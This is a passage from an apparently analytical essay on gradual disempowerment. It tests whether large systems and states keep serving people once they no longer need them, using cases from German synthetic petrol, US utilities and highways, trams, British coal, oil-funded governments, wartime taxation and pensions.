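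Researchers can easily reverse high prices in a simulation by changing the instructions or the model before the next period. The results move away from what customers want, but they aren't drift, because drift is also hard to reverse. Debt could make high prices harder to reverse, though the sellers in these experiments never borrowed money or built anything. If a utility borrowed money to build power stations because its software had been getting high prices, and a regulator later forced prices down, the utility might be unable to repay its bonds.

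## What past systems show about whom growth served and what ended it

Unlike the firms in the pricing experiments, large technical systems have loans to repay and buildings to keep in use. Some are old enough for historians to know how their growth ended. The questions for each are what drove it to expand, who gained, who could have stopped it, and what actually stopped it.

### Petrol from coal

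Hughes first wrote about technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia, the starting point for both fertiliser and explosives, by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. It opened a plant at Leuna in 1917. When the war ended, BASF had expensive equipment and staff with rare skills, and it needed something else to make with them. BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* lists its high-pressure products as ammonia in 1913, methanol in 1923 and petrol from coal in 1927.

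Coal contains less hydrogen than oil, so chemists can turn coal into oil by adding hydrogen, a process called hydrogenation. The German chemist Friedrich Bergius patented the idea in 1913. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes the commercial version. Workers ground the coal, mixed it with heavy oil and a catalyst, heated the paste to 300°C and pumped it into vessels where it combined with hydrogen at 230 times atmospheric pressure. A second stage broke the oil down into petrol.

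At Bergius's trial plant, treating a ton of coal cost 71 marks and produced liquids worth 141 marks. But on a commercial scale, synthetic petrol cost 190 marks a ton, more than double the price of imports. Carl Bosch, who had built up BASF's ammonia business, was personally committed to hydrogenation and pushed it through although the company's executive directors objected to the cost. At the end of 1925, BASF merged with other chemical companies to form IG Farben.

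The new industry already needed the state's help before Hitler came to power. According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*, a book on synthetic fuels, the German government raised the duty on imported oil in April 1930 from 77.40 to 129 marks a ton. If imported petrol cost 90 marks a ton, the old duty would have brought it to about 167 marks, still cheaper than Farben's product, and the new duty to 219 marks. This comparison is rough because the figures probably come from different years, but it suggests how much Farben's market depended on a tax that drivers paid.

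Even with the duty, Farben lost a great deal of money on hydrogenation. At the Nuremberg trial of its managers, a prosecutor put the losses before December 1933 at more than 300 million marks. Heinrich Bütefisch, a defendant, replied that payments for patents and know-how had reduced the true loss to about 150 million. The exchange is in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*.

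Nazi newspapers had been attacking the project, and in 1932 Bütefisch and a colleague went to see Hitler. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, Hitler assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support synthetic petrol. In December 1933, after he had taken power, the Ministry of Economics guaranteed Farben a price and a volume of sales, and in return Farben agreed to expand Leuna's output to 350,000 tons a year. A witness in the trial records at Mazal Library remembered telling a Nazi official that Leuna had to limit its output to 100,000 tons "for financial reasons", a limit the guarantee removed. By 1944 Germany had twelve hydrogenation plants, which made over three million tons of fuel that year and supplied most of what its armed forces used.

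Hughes argued that momentum helped bring Farben and the Nazis together. As Shields recounts, Hughes thought the company's engineers and chemists had "the drive to produce and the drive to create", and that peacetime products did not fully absorb their energy. The Depression then ruined the market for petrol, and Farben was determined to save the Leuna plant. Hughes did not deny that some managers may also have been willing collaborators, though the tribunal did not uphold the charge of conspiracy.

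The plant explains why Farben wanted a guaranteed buyer, but its directors could still have closed the petrol works before 1933 and accepted the loss, and the government could have refused to raise the duty. Bosch's role also fits the view that identifiable people drive momentum, since he prevailed over colleagues who had the same plant and staff to worry about.

The British company Imperial Chemical Industries used much the same hydrogenation technology as the German industry. It opened a plant at Billingham in 1935, made fuel there for the Royal Air Force during the war, and stopped in 1958 because the work no longer made economic sense. The technology alone can't explain why the German industry grew so much larger. The German government was preparing for war, and the country was short of both oil and foreign currency.

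German drivers gained little from this growth. Farben gained a secure profit, and the state gained fuel it could make without imports. Farben also used prisoners from Auschwitz to build a plant near the camp, and its need for their labour did nothing to protect them.

The Allies ended Germany's synthetic petrol industry by banning it in July 1945. They argued that the Nazis had created it for strategic reasons and that Germany had better uses for its coal. West Germany lifted the ban in 1951, but engineers had already converted its plants to refine ordinary petroleum. A kind of momentum therefore survived the defeat, because engineers had once again found a new use for the equipment. Synthetic petrol production did not recover in West Germany, and in East Germany it lasted only until the early 1960s.

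### Samuel Insull and the idle power station

American electric utilities grew for a reason much better for their customers. Samuel Insull, who took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892, realised that a power station costs almost as much when idle as when busy. He therefore set out to raise his stations' load factor by selling power in their idle hours.

A 100-megawatt power station might have fixed costs of $10 million a year, mostly interest on the loans that paid for it. Running at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would produce 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). If customers use 30% of that, each of the 262,800 MWh they buy has to cover about $38 of the fixed costs. If they use 60%, that falls to about $19.

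The utility can therefore gain by adding customers even at a low price. Suppose fuel costs another $5 per MWh, bringing the full cost at 30% use to $43. The utility signs up night-time customers who take another 262,800 MWh a year at $15. That price is less than half the full cost but $10 more than the cost of fuel, so the utility gains about $2.6 million a year. It can keep this money as profit, use it to cut its first customers' price by $10 to $33, or do some of each, which would make everyone better off.

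This works only if the new customers avoid the busiest hour. If they all want electricity in the evening, the utility has to build a second station, and each MWh carries $38 of fixed costs again. Insull dealt with this by sending each customer a two-part bill, as PBS's *Insull's Great Insight* describes. One charge covered the customer's share of peak demand, and the other covered the electricity itself. A shop that had already paid for its evening lights could run a fan all morning for very little more.

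Insull also tried to increase demand for electricity. PBS's *Pushing Power* describes how he offered deals to all-night restaurants and encouraged factories to run night shifts. He sent lorries full of electric irons through the streets and lent the irons free for six months to anyone who signed up. Large contracts helped him borrow. The historian Harold Platt told PBS that Insull agreed to power Chicago's street railways, whose owners could not raise money, and then used the contract to finance the huge Fisk Street station, which opened in 1903.

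The irons fit Winner's account of organisations that spread the needs they serve, because Insull helped create the demand for his electricity. But a household could return the iron after six months, and Insull kept cutting his rates as he sold more electricity, so people still got something they valued for less money.

In *Fifteen years later*, Hirsh (2013) calls the resulting arrangement the "utility consensus". Managers, investors, engineers, politicians and customers all expected to gain if each area had one regulated monopoly, which could build larger and cheaper power stations than several competing firms could. The managers had campaigned for this protection from competition. According to the summary of Hirsh's book on the subject on the bookseller Powell's website, regulation then gave them great and unexpected political and economic power.

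Investors did less well than customers. Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932, and many small shareholders lost their savings. The power stations kept running, and demand soon grew again.

### How the utilities lost their momentum

State regulators could have slowed this growth at any time, because utilities needed their approval to build and to set prices. But for decades regulators approved new power stations easily, since prices were falling and they had little reason to refuse.

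According to Hirsh, the trouble began in the late 1960s, when power stations stopped becoming more efficient. The causes included both the equipment and the behaviour of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers. According to the summary at Blackwell's of an earlier book by Hirsh, most managers either did not recognise how serious the problem was or did not want to believe it. After many years in which growth had reduced costs, they treated their difficulties as matters of finance and public relations.

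Then fuel prices rose sharply in 1973, and the utilities could no longer offset the increase with better technology. They raised their prices, and customers used less electricity. Consumption had roughly doubled every ten years since the Second World War, but it fell in 1974 and again in 1982. From 1973 to 2012 it grew by about 2% a year, which means doubling every 35 years.

Growth had once lowered prices, which encouraged more growth, but now falling demand could raise prices and reduce demand further. If customers of the 100-megawatt station cut their use from 60% of its capacity to 50%, the fixed cost per MWh rises from $19 to about $23, because the same total is spread over fewer units. The utility then has to charge more for each unit, which gives customers another reason to save.

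In this case, utilities did build less when people wanted less electricity, but they were slow to do so. Many kept forecasting rapid growth for years after it had ended, and started power stations that they later cancelled. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two nuclear reactors that they had abandoned. Existing loans and construction contracts kept projects going for years, but didn't create demand for the electricity.

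Regulators now began to side with customers and to demand more effort to save energy. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), which required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers at the price the utilities would have paid to generate it themselves or buy it elsewhere. The law covered small plants that used renewable sources, and factories and other sites that produced both electricity and useful heat. It was meant to save energy, but Hirsh writes that it "inadvertently" encouraged deregulation.

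The independent producers supplied a small share of electricity. Resources' *Electric Utilities Face Increased Competition*, written in the 1980s, put it at between 4% and 10% in Texas, California and New England, and at 3% or less elsewhere. They mattered because their costs were often close to the utilities' costs, and a monopoly was much harder to justify if a paper mill could make electricity as cheaply. In 1992 another federal law let states open their markets further, and by October 2000 laws in 23 states allowed customers to choose their supplier.

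PURPA helped end the utilities' momentum by opening the way to competitors, but technology, fuel prices and customers had already weakened that momentum. A review of Hirsh's book *Power Loss* describes a "partial downfall" of the utility elites, which seems about right. They lost much of their control, but the grid remained and Americans' electricity use kept growing.

California also shows that ending one kind of momentum does not guarantee a better system. The state opened its electricity market in March 1998, when wholesale power cost just under $20 per MWh. Supplies ran short in 2000, and some companies kept power off the market to raise prices. The average wholesale price peaked above $300 in February 2001. The state had frozen what two of the three big utilities charged households, so they could not pass the increase on, and one of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, went bankrupt.

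Customers then cut back quickly. In June 2001 peak demand was 14% lower than a year earlier, and over the whole year Californians used almost 7% less electricity. They had a lot of help from the state, which paid people to buy efficient appliances and ran new conservation programmes. To secure supplies and escape its existing costly obligations, the state also signed long-term contracts at about $70 per MWh. By early 2002 the market price was half that, and California was trying to renegotiate $43 billion of commitments.

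### Roads that paid for more roads

Unlike Insull's companies, American highways had a source of money that rose with use and that the government had to spend on expansion. In 1956 Congress approved a 41,000-mile network of interstate highways and set up the Highway Trust Fund to pay for it. Petrol taxes, which had previously gone into the government's general budget, now went into the fund. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of an interstate, so a state that turned one down gave up nine federal dollars for every dollar it saved.

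A simple example shows how such a fund can sustain growth. Suppose each kilometre of lane brings in fuel tax every year equal to 5% of the cost of building another. If new lanes attract as much traffic as old ones, the network can grow by 5% a year and double in about fourteen years without anyone voting for more money. But older roads need repairs, which take a growing share of the tax, so growth slows. The process also stops working if new roads only spread existing traffic more thinly.

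In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner tested how traffic responds to new roads. They compared American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. A simple comparison would mislead, because planners build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner therefore also used differences in road networks that went back to a 1947 highway plan, nineteenth-century railway lines and the routes of early explorers. These influenced where highways were built but were unlikely to reflect recent changes in traffic.

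Duranton and Turner found that traffic on interstate highways rose in proportion to the length of the lanes. A city that added 10% more lanes got about 10% more driving, so its roads were as crowded as before. The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from lorries and from people who moved to the area. Very little of it came from other roads. They also found no evidence that more public transport reduced traffic.

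This is close to the pattern Winner feared, since building roads created the traffic that seemed to justify more of them. But the extra journeys also let people visit relatives, take better jobs and get cheaper goods, and congestion figures don't measure those benefits. The finding does undermine the usual promise that a wider road will relieve congestion.

Much of the harm fell on people who lived where the roads were built. Federal road building displaced about a million Americans between 1957 and 1977, and planners often routed roads through poor or Black neighbourhoods, where land was cheap and residents had little political influence.

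Some cities refused new highways. In 1959 San Francisco's elected board of supervisors voted against seven of the city's ten planned freeways. In Massachusetts, Governor Francis Sargent stopped work on most new highways around Boston in 1970 and later cancelled several of them. Sargent had once run the public works department that built the state's highways. He won an election later in 1970. This is one of the cases that support Winner's critics, because somebody in charge of a large system changed its course and kept his job.

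Congress also changed the incentives by allowing cities, from 1973, to give up planned interstates and spend the money on public transport. A governor who rejected a road no longer had to lose the money. Boston still got an enormous highway project, the Big Dig, which moved an elevated road into a tunnel. *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* (Zachary, 2014) reports that Hughes, who studied the project late in his career, thought constant public input had shaped its engineering and management more than technology or economics had.

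These revolts blocked particular roads through cities, but most of the national network went ahead as planned. Congress did more to weaken the fund, without really intending to, by leaving the petrol tax at 18.4 cents a gallon for decades after 1993. Inflation and more efficient cars reduced what the tax could buy, and from 2008 Congress had to top up the fund from general taxation. Road spending then had to compete with other uses of public money, at least in principle.

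### Systems under attack

Mature systems often reach a stage that Sovacool and colleagues call contestation, in which rival groups dispute who controls the system or what it should do. The dispute may lead to decline, or the system may adapt and carry on.

Such contests can be slow. In South Africa the state-owned company Eskom controls almost all of the electricity system. In 2011 the government began buying power from independent producers, mostly wind and solar, and it eventually chose 77 projects totaling more than 5,000 megawatts. Prices for new wind and solar power fell by more than half in three years, which gave Eskom's rivals a chance. But Eskom still controlled access to the grid, and it responded by delaying the contracts it was supposed to sign.

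Accidents can force change much faster. In October 2000 a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield, north of London, a few years after the government privatised the railways. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracks at 3,400 places on the network, and trains had to slow down at 850 of them. The government and the industry then reorganised the finances and management of the whole railway. Hughes's own examples of lost momentum, which Shields collects, are similar. The Three Mile Island accident set back American nuclear power, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger diverted the crewed space programme.

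A crisis gives people a chance to change a system, but they may not use that chance to help those who suffered most. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government spent about $14 billion on the city's flood defences. The Army Corps of Engineers never fully repaired the levees closest to many rural and minority areas, and people moved back into places that were still unsafe.

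### Trams and coal

Trams are the clearest case of a large system that lost to its rivals. American cities began to adopt electric trams in 1888, and by the First World War nearly every town of more than 10,000 people had them. Their first serious competitors were jitneys, unlicensed shared taxis that took as much as half of some companies' passengers around 1915. The tram companies used the law to put most jitneys out of business, but they could not do the same to buses and private cars.

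Buses were faster and more comfortable than trams, and passengers could get off at the kerb instead of in the middle of the street. The number of cars in the United States also rose, from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929. Sovacool and colleagues report that trams provided all public transport in American cities in 1914. By 1937, only 4% of cities with public transport relied on trams alone, while half had only buses. In Burlington, Vermont, a crowd celebrated in 1929 by burning the city's last tram.

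Another large system, the one built around cars and roads, replaced the trams. Many people blame General Motors, which helped finance a company that bought tram lines and replaced them with buses. That company contributed to the decline, but it did most of this from the late 1930s, when trams had already lost much of their business.

British coal declined over a much longer period. In 1952 smog in London killed thousands, and Parliament responded with Clean Air Acts that restricted coal fires. Households switched to gas and industry to oil. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, saw the coal industry as a monopoly that resisted market forces. After the government privatised electricity in the 1990s, the new companies built gas-fired power stations, which displaced 50 million tons of coal. According to Sovacool and colleagues, British coal production fell from 44 million tons in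 1995 to 9 million in 2015. Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

The coal case counts against Winner's claim that anyone in charge of a large system would have to keep it growing. British governments of both parties reduced the industry while mines, railways and power stations still depended on it. But they could do this because they had other fuels, so reducing coal didn't mean losing electricity.

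Large systems often stop growing or lose their leading position, but they rarely disappear. Sovacool and colleagues write that established systems "rarely undergo full decline or displacement". French railways' share of goods traffic on land, for example, fell from above 70% in the 1920s to below 40% in the 1970s as motorways took over, but France still has a large railway.

### Whom the growth served

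Many users gained from these systems, often for decades. Electricity became cheaper, homes became more comfortable and factories produced more. Trams let people live further from work, and highways did the same for more people over greater distances. German synthetic petrol was the only system that grew quickly even though imports could have given its ordinary customers almost all the same benefits at lower cost.

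The benefits also changed as the systems aged. In 1910 a new power station in Chicago usually lowered prices. By 1975 a new one often raised them, because it cost more to build and was no more efficient than the last. Managers, lenders and regulators were doing roughly what their predecessors had done, but growth no longer helped customers as it once had. It is therefore better to ask what the most recent additions to the grid did for people than whether the grid as a whole served them.

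Companies also served some people much better than others. In the rural United States in the 1930s and 1940s, electricity companies rushed to connect wealthy farmers and densely populated areas, and avoided poorer and more remote ones. Sovacool and colleagues describe how British utilities concentrated on profitable customers once their networks were large enough. Poorer households got prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the money ran out. The company therefore didn't have to disconnect anyone, and its records might not show an unheated household as a problem.

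This weakens the idea that systems serve people because they need customers. A utility needs only enough customers to pay its costs, so people with little money may already have very little influence over a system that serves the majority well.

### How far these cases can be trusted

These systems were not chosen at random. Hughes picked hydrogenation and electric power because they seemed to have momentum, and historians rarely write at length about networks that never grew. Suppose investors start a hundred systems, ninety fail early, and the other ten grow for fifty years. A historian who studies only the ten will find powerful interests behind each and may conclude that growth is almost impossible to stop. A historian who also studied the ninety failures would see that growth usually stops by itself. The jitneys are one of the few failures here, and they are included only because they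 competed with the trams.

Sovacool and colleagues have the opposite problem in their section on decline. They chose trams, British coal and French railways to illustrate how systems shrink, so these cases can't show how often systems do shrink. Both sets of cases help explain how growth continues or ends, but we can't use either to estimate how likely a new system is to keep growing.

The cases also lack pairs of similar systems in which one had heavier debts or a guaranteed source of money, and researchers would learn more from such pairs. The hydrogenation plants in Germany and Britain come closest, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the guarantee.

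### Which brakes relied on people the system needed

Gradual disempowerment would be most worrying if past systems had stopped mainly because they needed people. The table groups the checks on those systems by who imposed them.

| What slowed or stopped growth | Examples | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival system | Buses and cars against trams, gas against coal | Customers who could switch |
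| Lower demand | American electricity after 1973, California in 2001 | Customers who used less |
| Law or local refusal | PURPA, the Clean Air Acts, cancelled freeways | Voters, officials and judges |
| A technical limit | Power stations that stopped improving | Nobody |
| Foreign power | The 1945 ban on synthetic petrol | The Allied governments |

The first two brakes were among the most powerful, and both relied directly on customers, whose money the system needed to pay its debts. Customers only had to stop buying and did not need to organise or understand the system. Having an alternative, such as a bus or a subsidy for a better refrigerator, helped a great deal.

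None of the systems in the table stopped growing because the people who ran it refused to work. British miners went on strike for almost a year in 1984 and 1985, but they were trying to keep their pits open. They lost, partly because the government had built up large stocks of coal and power companies could burn oil instead. Ten years earlier, when stocks were smaller, a miners' strike had helped to bring down a government. The different outcomes support the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that workers lose influence when others can manage without them. The later strike also suggests that workers may use that influence to protect a system as readily as to restrain it.

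People's legal power to block a system's growth did not depend on whether the system needed them. San Francisco's residents could block a freeway even though no road builder needed them as workers, just as British councils once kept out large electricity networks. But every government in the freeway cases needed its citizens, so those cases can't show whether such refusals would still work under a government that did not.

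Two of the systems could grow without each customer's approval. After December 1933, Farben could expand Leuna whether or not drivers wanted expensive petrol, because the state had promised to make up the difference. American road builders had a milder version of the same protection. A driver who opposed a new highway helped pay for it every time she filled her tank, and she could stop paying only by giving up driving. In both cases, only the government that had arranged the money could halt the expansion.

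## Whether institutions serve people only because they need them

American drivers who wanted fewer roads had to persuade a government, so it matters why governments listen to people. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on the premise that governments listen largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The strong version of this premise is that institutions serve people only because they need them. A weaker version is that need is one reason among several, and that laws, elections and sympathy would keep some of their influence without it.

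Oil states offer the closest thing to a test, because their governments suddenly received a large income from somewhere else.

### Governments paid by oil

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from foreigners, usually by selling them a natural resource. In the standard definition, only a few people produce this income, while the rest share or spend it. Ross notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours.

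The theory begins with the kings of early modern England and France, whose subjects demanded a say in government when the kings tried to raise taxes. A ruler with oil money can avoid taxing people, so they have less to bargain with and less reason to ask where the money goes. The ruler can also buy off opponents, stop independent groups from forming, and pay for more soldiers. Only the argument about taxes depends on people losing leverage, because any government with enough money can hire soldiers, even if the money comes from taxes.

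Some specialists doubt the argument about taxes. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy. But *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, a later review by Ross (2015), describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports the argument. Villagers monitored officials more closely when the experimenters had them think of public money as taxes, but not when they had them think of it as a windfall.

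### Comparing one country with another

In a 2001 study, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and predicted the score from conditions five years earlier. These included fuel and mineral exports, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the country's earlier democracy score.

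With the other conditions held constant, a country's score was about 0.035 points lower for each percentage point of GDP it earned from fuel exports. In Kuwait and Nigeria, these exports were about 45% of GDP, which implies a score about one and a half points lower. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them before it reaches the state.

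Ross then tested the possible explanations. When he took account of each government's revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Government spending and military budgets each accounted for less than a tenth of the effect. If these estimates are roughly right, lost bargaining over taxes explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

Comparing different countries was also a problem, because Saudi Arabia and Sweden would have different governments even if neither had oil, and no list of conditions can capture every difference. Researchers can instead compare each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geography. Ross also tried this and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

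### Comparing each country with its own past

Ten years later, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) focused on this comparison, using records that went back to 1800. It examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no general "resource curse".

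Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analysed the same data and agreed with this conclusion only for the years before about 1980. They pointed out that most of the two centuries could reveal very little, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept worse terms. One estimate they cite is that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

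They also objected that comparing a country with its own past is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average democracy score of oil countries rises from 20 to 30 out of 100, while that of all other countries rises from 40 to 70. Every oil country may have become more democratic, yet oil may still have held them all back. In reality, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the oil producers.

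This is the best evidence in the oil literature for the premise. Many of these countries had oil both before and after the 1970s, but their governments received most of the money only afterwards, and so depended less on their people's taxes. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove this was the cause.

The estimated size of the effect also depends on when the effect is assumed to have begun. A substantial rise in oil income, of about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores.

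Researchers have continued to disagree about whether oil reduces democracy. Ross cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that it does. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, judged that researchers were perhaps further from agreement than a decade earlier.

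Some of them are answering different questions. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that scholars have used "curse" to mean that oil makes governments less democratic, that it helps existing autocracies survive, or that it makes any kind of government more stable. The second claim has the most support. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus about the curse as a whole, but substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

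The theory is hard to apply to AI in democracies because the strongest oil evidence is about governments that never answered to their citizens. Citizens of a democracy want to know whether a government that already answers to them would stop doing so if it no longer needed their work. In Ross's review, some studies report that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no such benefit, and a few suggest that it protects rich democracies but endangers poor ones.

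### Democracies that found oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that received oil money without losing its democracy. Norwegian men had won the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before drillers found a large oilfield in 1969. By 1995 fuel exports made up 13% of Norway's GDP, but Ross saw no sign that oil had harmed democracy there, or in Britain or the United States. According to his model, oil would harm democracy less in rich countries. An oilfield worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points at $8,000.

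Established institutions helped Norway decide what to do with its oil money. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and a guideline limits normal government spending from the fund, currently to about 3% of its value a year. Parliament debates the spending in public. A politician who wanted to use the fund to reward supporters would have to get past auditors, courts and newspapers that existed before the oil income.

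A country doesn't have to be rich for this to work. Botswana was very poor at independence in 1966, and geologists found diamonds there soon afterwards. It has held regular elections ever since, although it came first on Ross's list of countries that relied on non-fuel minerals. In 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, found signs of an oil curse only when they did not account for countries' existing institutions. More recently, Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery had not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics.

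These cases count against the strong form of the premise, but Norway's government never stopped needing Norwegians. It still taxes their incomes and purchases heavily, partly because the guideline stops it from replacing those taxes with oil money. Norwegian voters chose, in effect, to keep their government dependent on them. They could do this because most of them had jobs and could pay the taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, citizens might have little income to tax, even if their government wanted to keep depending on them.

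Alaska went further than Norway by abolishing its personal income tax in 1980 and paying residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Residents had no state income tax they could threaten to withhold, but they could still vote. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends. This is a small piece of evidence that elections can protect people who receive money from a government without paying for it, though federal law and courts also protected Alaskans.

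A few workers could produce large AI profits, as they can with oil. But those profits would go first to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that failed to tax those companies would still need revenue from everyone else.

### Armies, taxes and the vote

Governments have also needed people to fight. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and let men who had served vote at 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

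New Zealand, however, gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace. Switzerland trained most of its able-bodied men as soldiers, but women couldn't vote in national elections there until 1971. The Swiss case fits the premise rather well, since the state asked men for military service and gave them the vote, but New Zealand is harder to explain this way.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage looked for a similar pattern in the taxes of twenty countries over two centuries. Giving more people the vote did little to raise taxes on the rich, but wars fought with mass armies raised them a great deal. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% before the First World War to 77% by 1918. Countries that stayed out of the war raised their rates much less.

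Scheve and Stasavage favor fairness, rather than the need to bargain with soldiers, as the explanation for why governments taxed the rich in wartime. If the state was forcing poor men to risk their lives, many people thought it should take something comparable from the rich, especially from those making money from the war. So shared norms mattered, but this norm had force because ordinary people were making a sacrifice, and a war fought by machines would not require one.

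Scheve and Stasavage also argue that railways made mass armies possible, by moving and feeding millions of men, and that precise modern weapons later made such large armies less useful. The decline of mass armies is a partial test of what happens when a state stops needing people. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. The top American tax rate then fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though there were other reasons, including new economic ideas. Neither country took the vote away from men it no longer needed as soldiers.

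The vote may have lasted because it is harder to remove. Legislators can cut a tax in an ordinary budget, but to shrink the electorate they must act against people who can still vote them out. Both governments also still needed these men as workers and taxpayers, so the test covers only one kind of dependence.

Dafoe argues that rivalry forces countries to adopt new technology, and a similar argument applies to rights. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues examine how competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states are connected. Rivalry favours states that grant rights if educated citizens with a stake in their country make better soldiers and workers. But if automated armies and factories do better still, it favours states that spend less on their citizens. This process selects for states that are good to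 live in only when treating people well also helps those states win.

There is some evidence that rivalry spreads technology. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Leaders then worry more about attack or coercion and do more to promote new technology. This suggests that governments with strong rivals would be quick to automate.

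It is less clear that rivalry makes governments demand more from their people. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders gather as many resources as they can whether or not they face foreign competition. It also finds that competition can produce large, decentralised empires in some conditions and centralised states in others. If the paper is right about leaders, an international agreement to slow military automation would remove one pressure on governments, but rulers would still have their own reasons to prefer machines.

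### People whose work nobody needs

Pensioners are the most obvious problem for the strong form of the premise. Most do no paid work, yet rich countries spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions and protect pensioners' legal rights as fully as anyone else's.

Older people vote in large numbers, which is one explanation for public pensions, but votes can't be the whole explanation if dictatorships pay pensions too. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies and other countries spent about the same share of their income on pensions, after allowing for differences in wealth and the age of their populations.

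Pensioners also have relatives who work. If a government stopped paying pensions, millions of workers would have to support their parents and would lose the pensions they expect for themselves. The economy needs these workers, so their interest in keeping pensions gives pensioners some protection. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that this protection would disappear if AI replaced the workers as well.

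A third explanation is the widespread belief that people who have worked all their lives deserve an income afterwards. That belief could outlast the need for work by decades. But it might not help a generation that never had jobs, because its members could not say they had earned their pensions.

People with severe disabilities since birth are a better test, because many have never worked. Democracies today generally give them an income and legal protection, which suggests that sympathy and a belief in equal rights can matter without any economic need. But these norms can fail. Nazi Germany murdered more than 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its propaganda emphasized how much they cost. Hitler officially halted the programme in August 1941, after relatives and churchmen protested, but staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Historians disagree about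 how much the protests mattered. If they did matter, one reason may be that the regime needed the relatives' support during the war.

Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they can't vote and employers have often treated them badly. Qatari citizens are much less necessary to the economy, yet they receive secure jobs and generous benefits. The state could hardly function without its foreign workers, but it can replace any one of them and deport those who organise. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them, which slaves and deportable workers usually can't do.

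The Qatari citizens' position may offer only limited hope for a world in which AI does the work. Only a few hundred thousand people share an enormous income, and many have family or tribal ties to the people in power. They also have little power to change their rulers. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, they may be rich but relatively disempowered.

### Whether people are needed less yet

If AI were already reducing the need for human work, workers' share of income would probably fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% covers the whole economy, so the difference between the two doesn't measure a decline. Worldwide, the International Labour Organization estimated that workers' share fell only slightly, from 53.0% in 2014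 to 52.4% in 2024.

AI probably did not cause most of the American decline, much of which happened between 2000 and the early 2010s. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker trade unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people.

Evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll company and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They found no such decline among experienced workers in the same occupations. If companies are using AI to do work that beginners used to do, they may, like the hospital in the earlier example, be training too few future experts.

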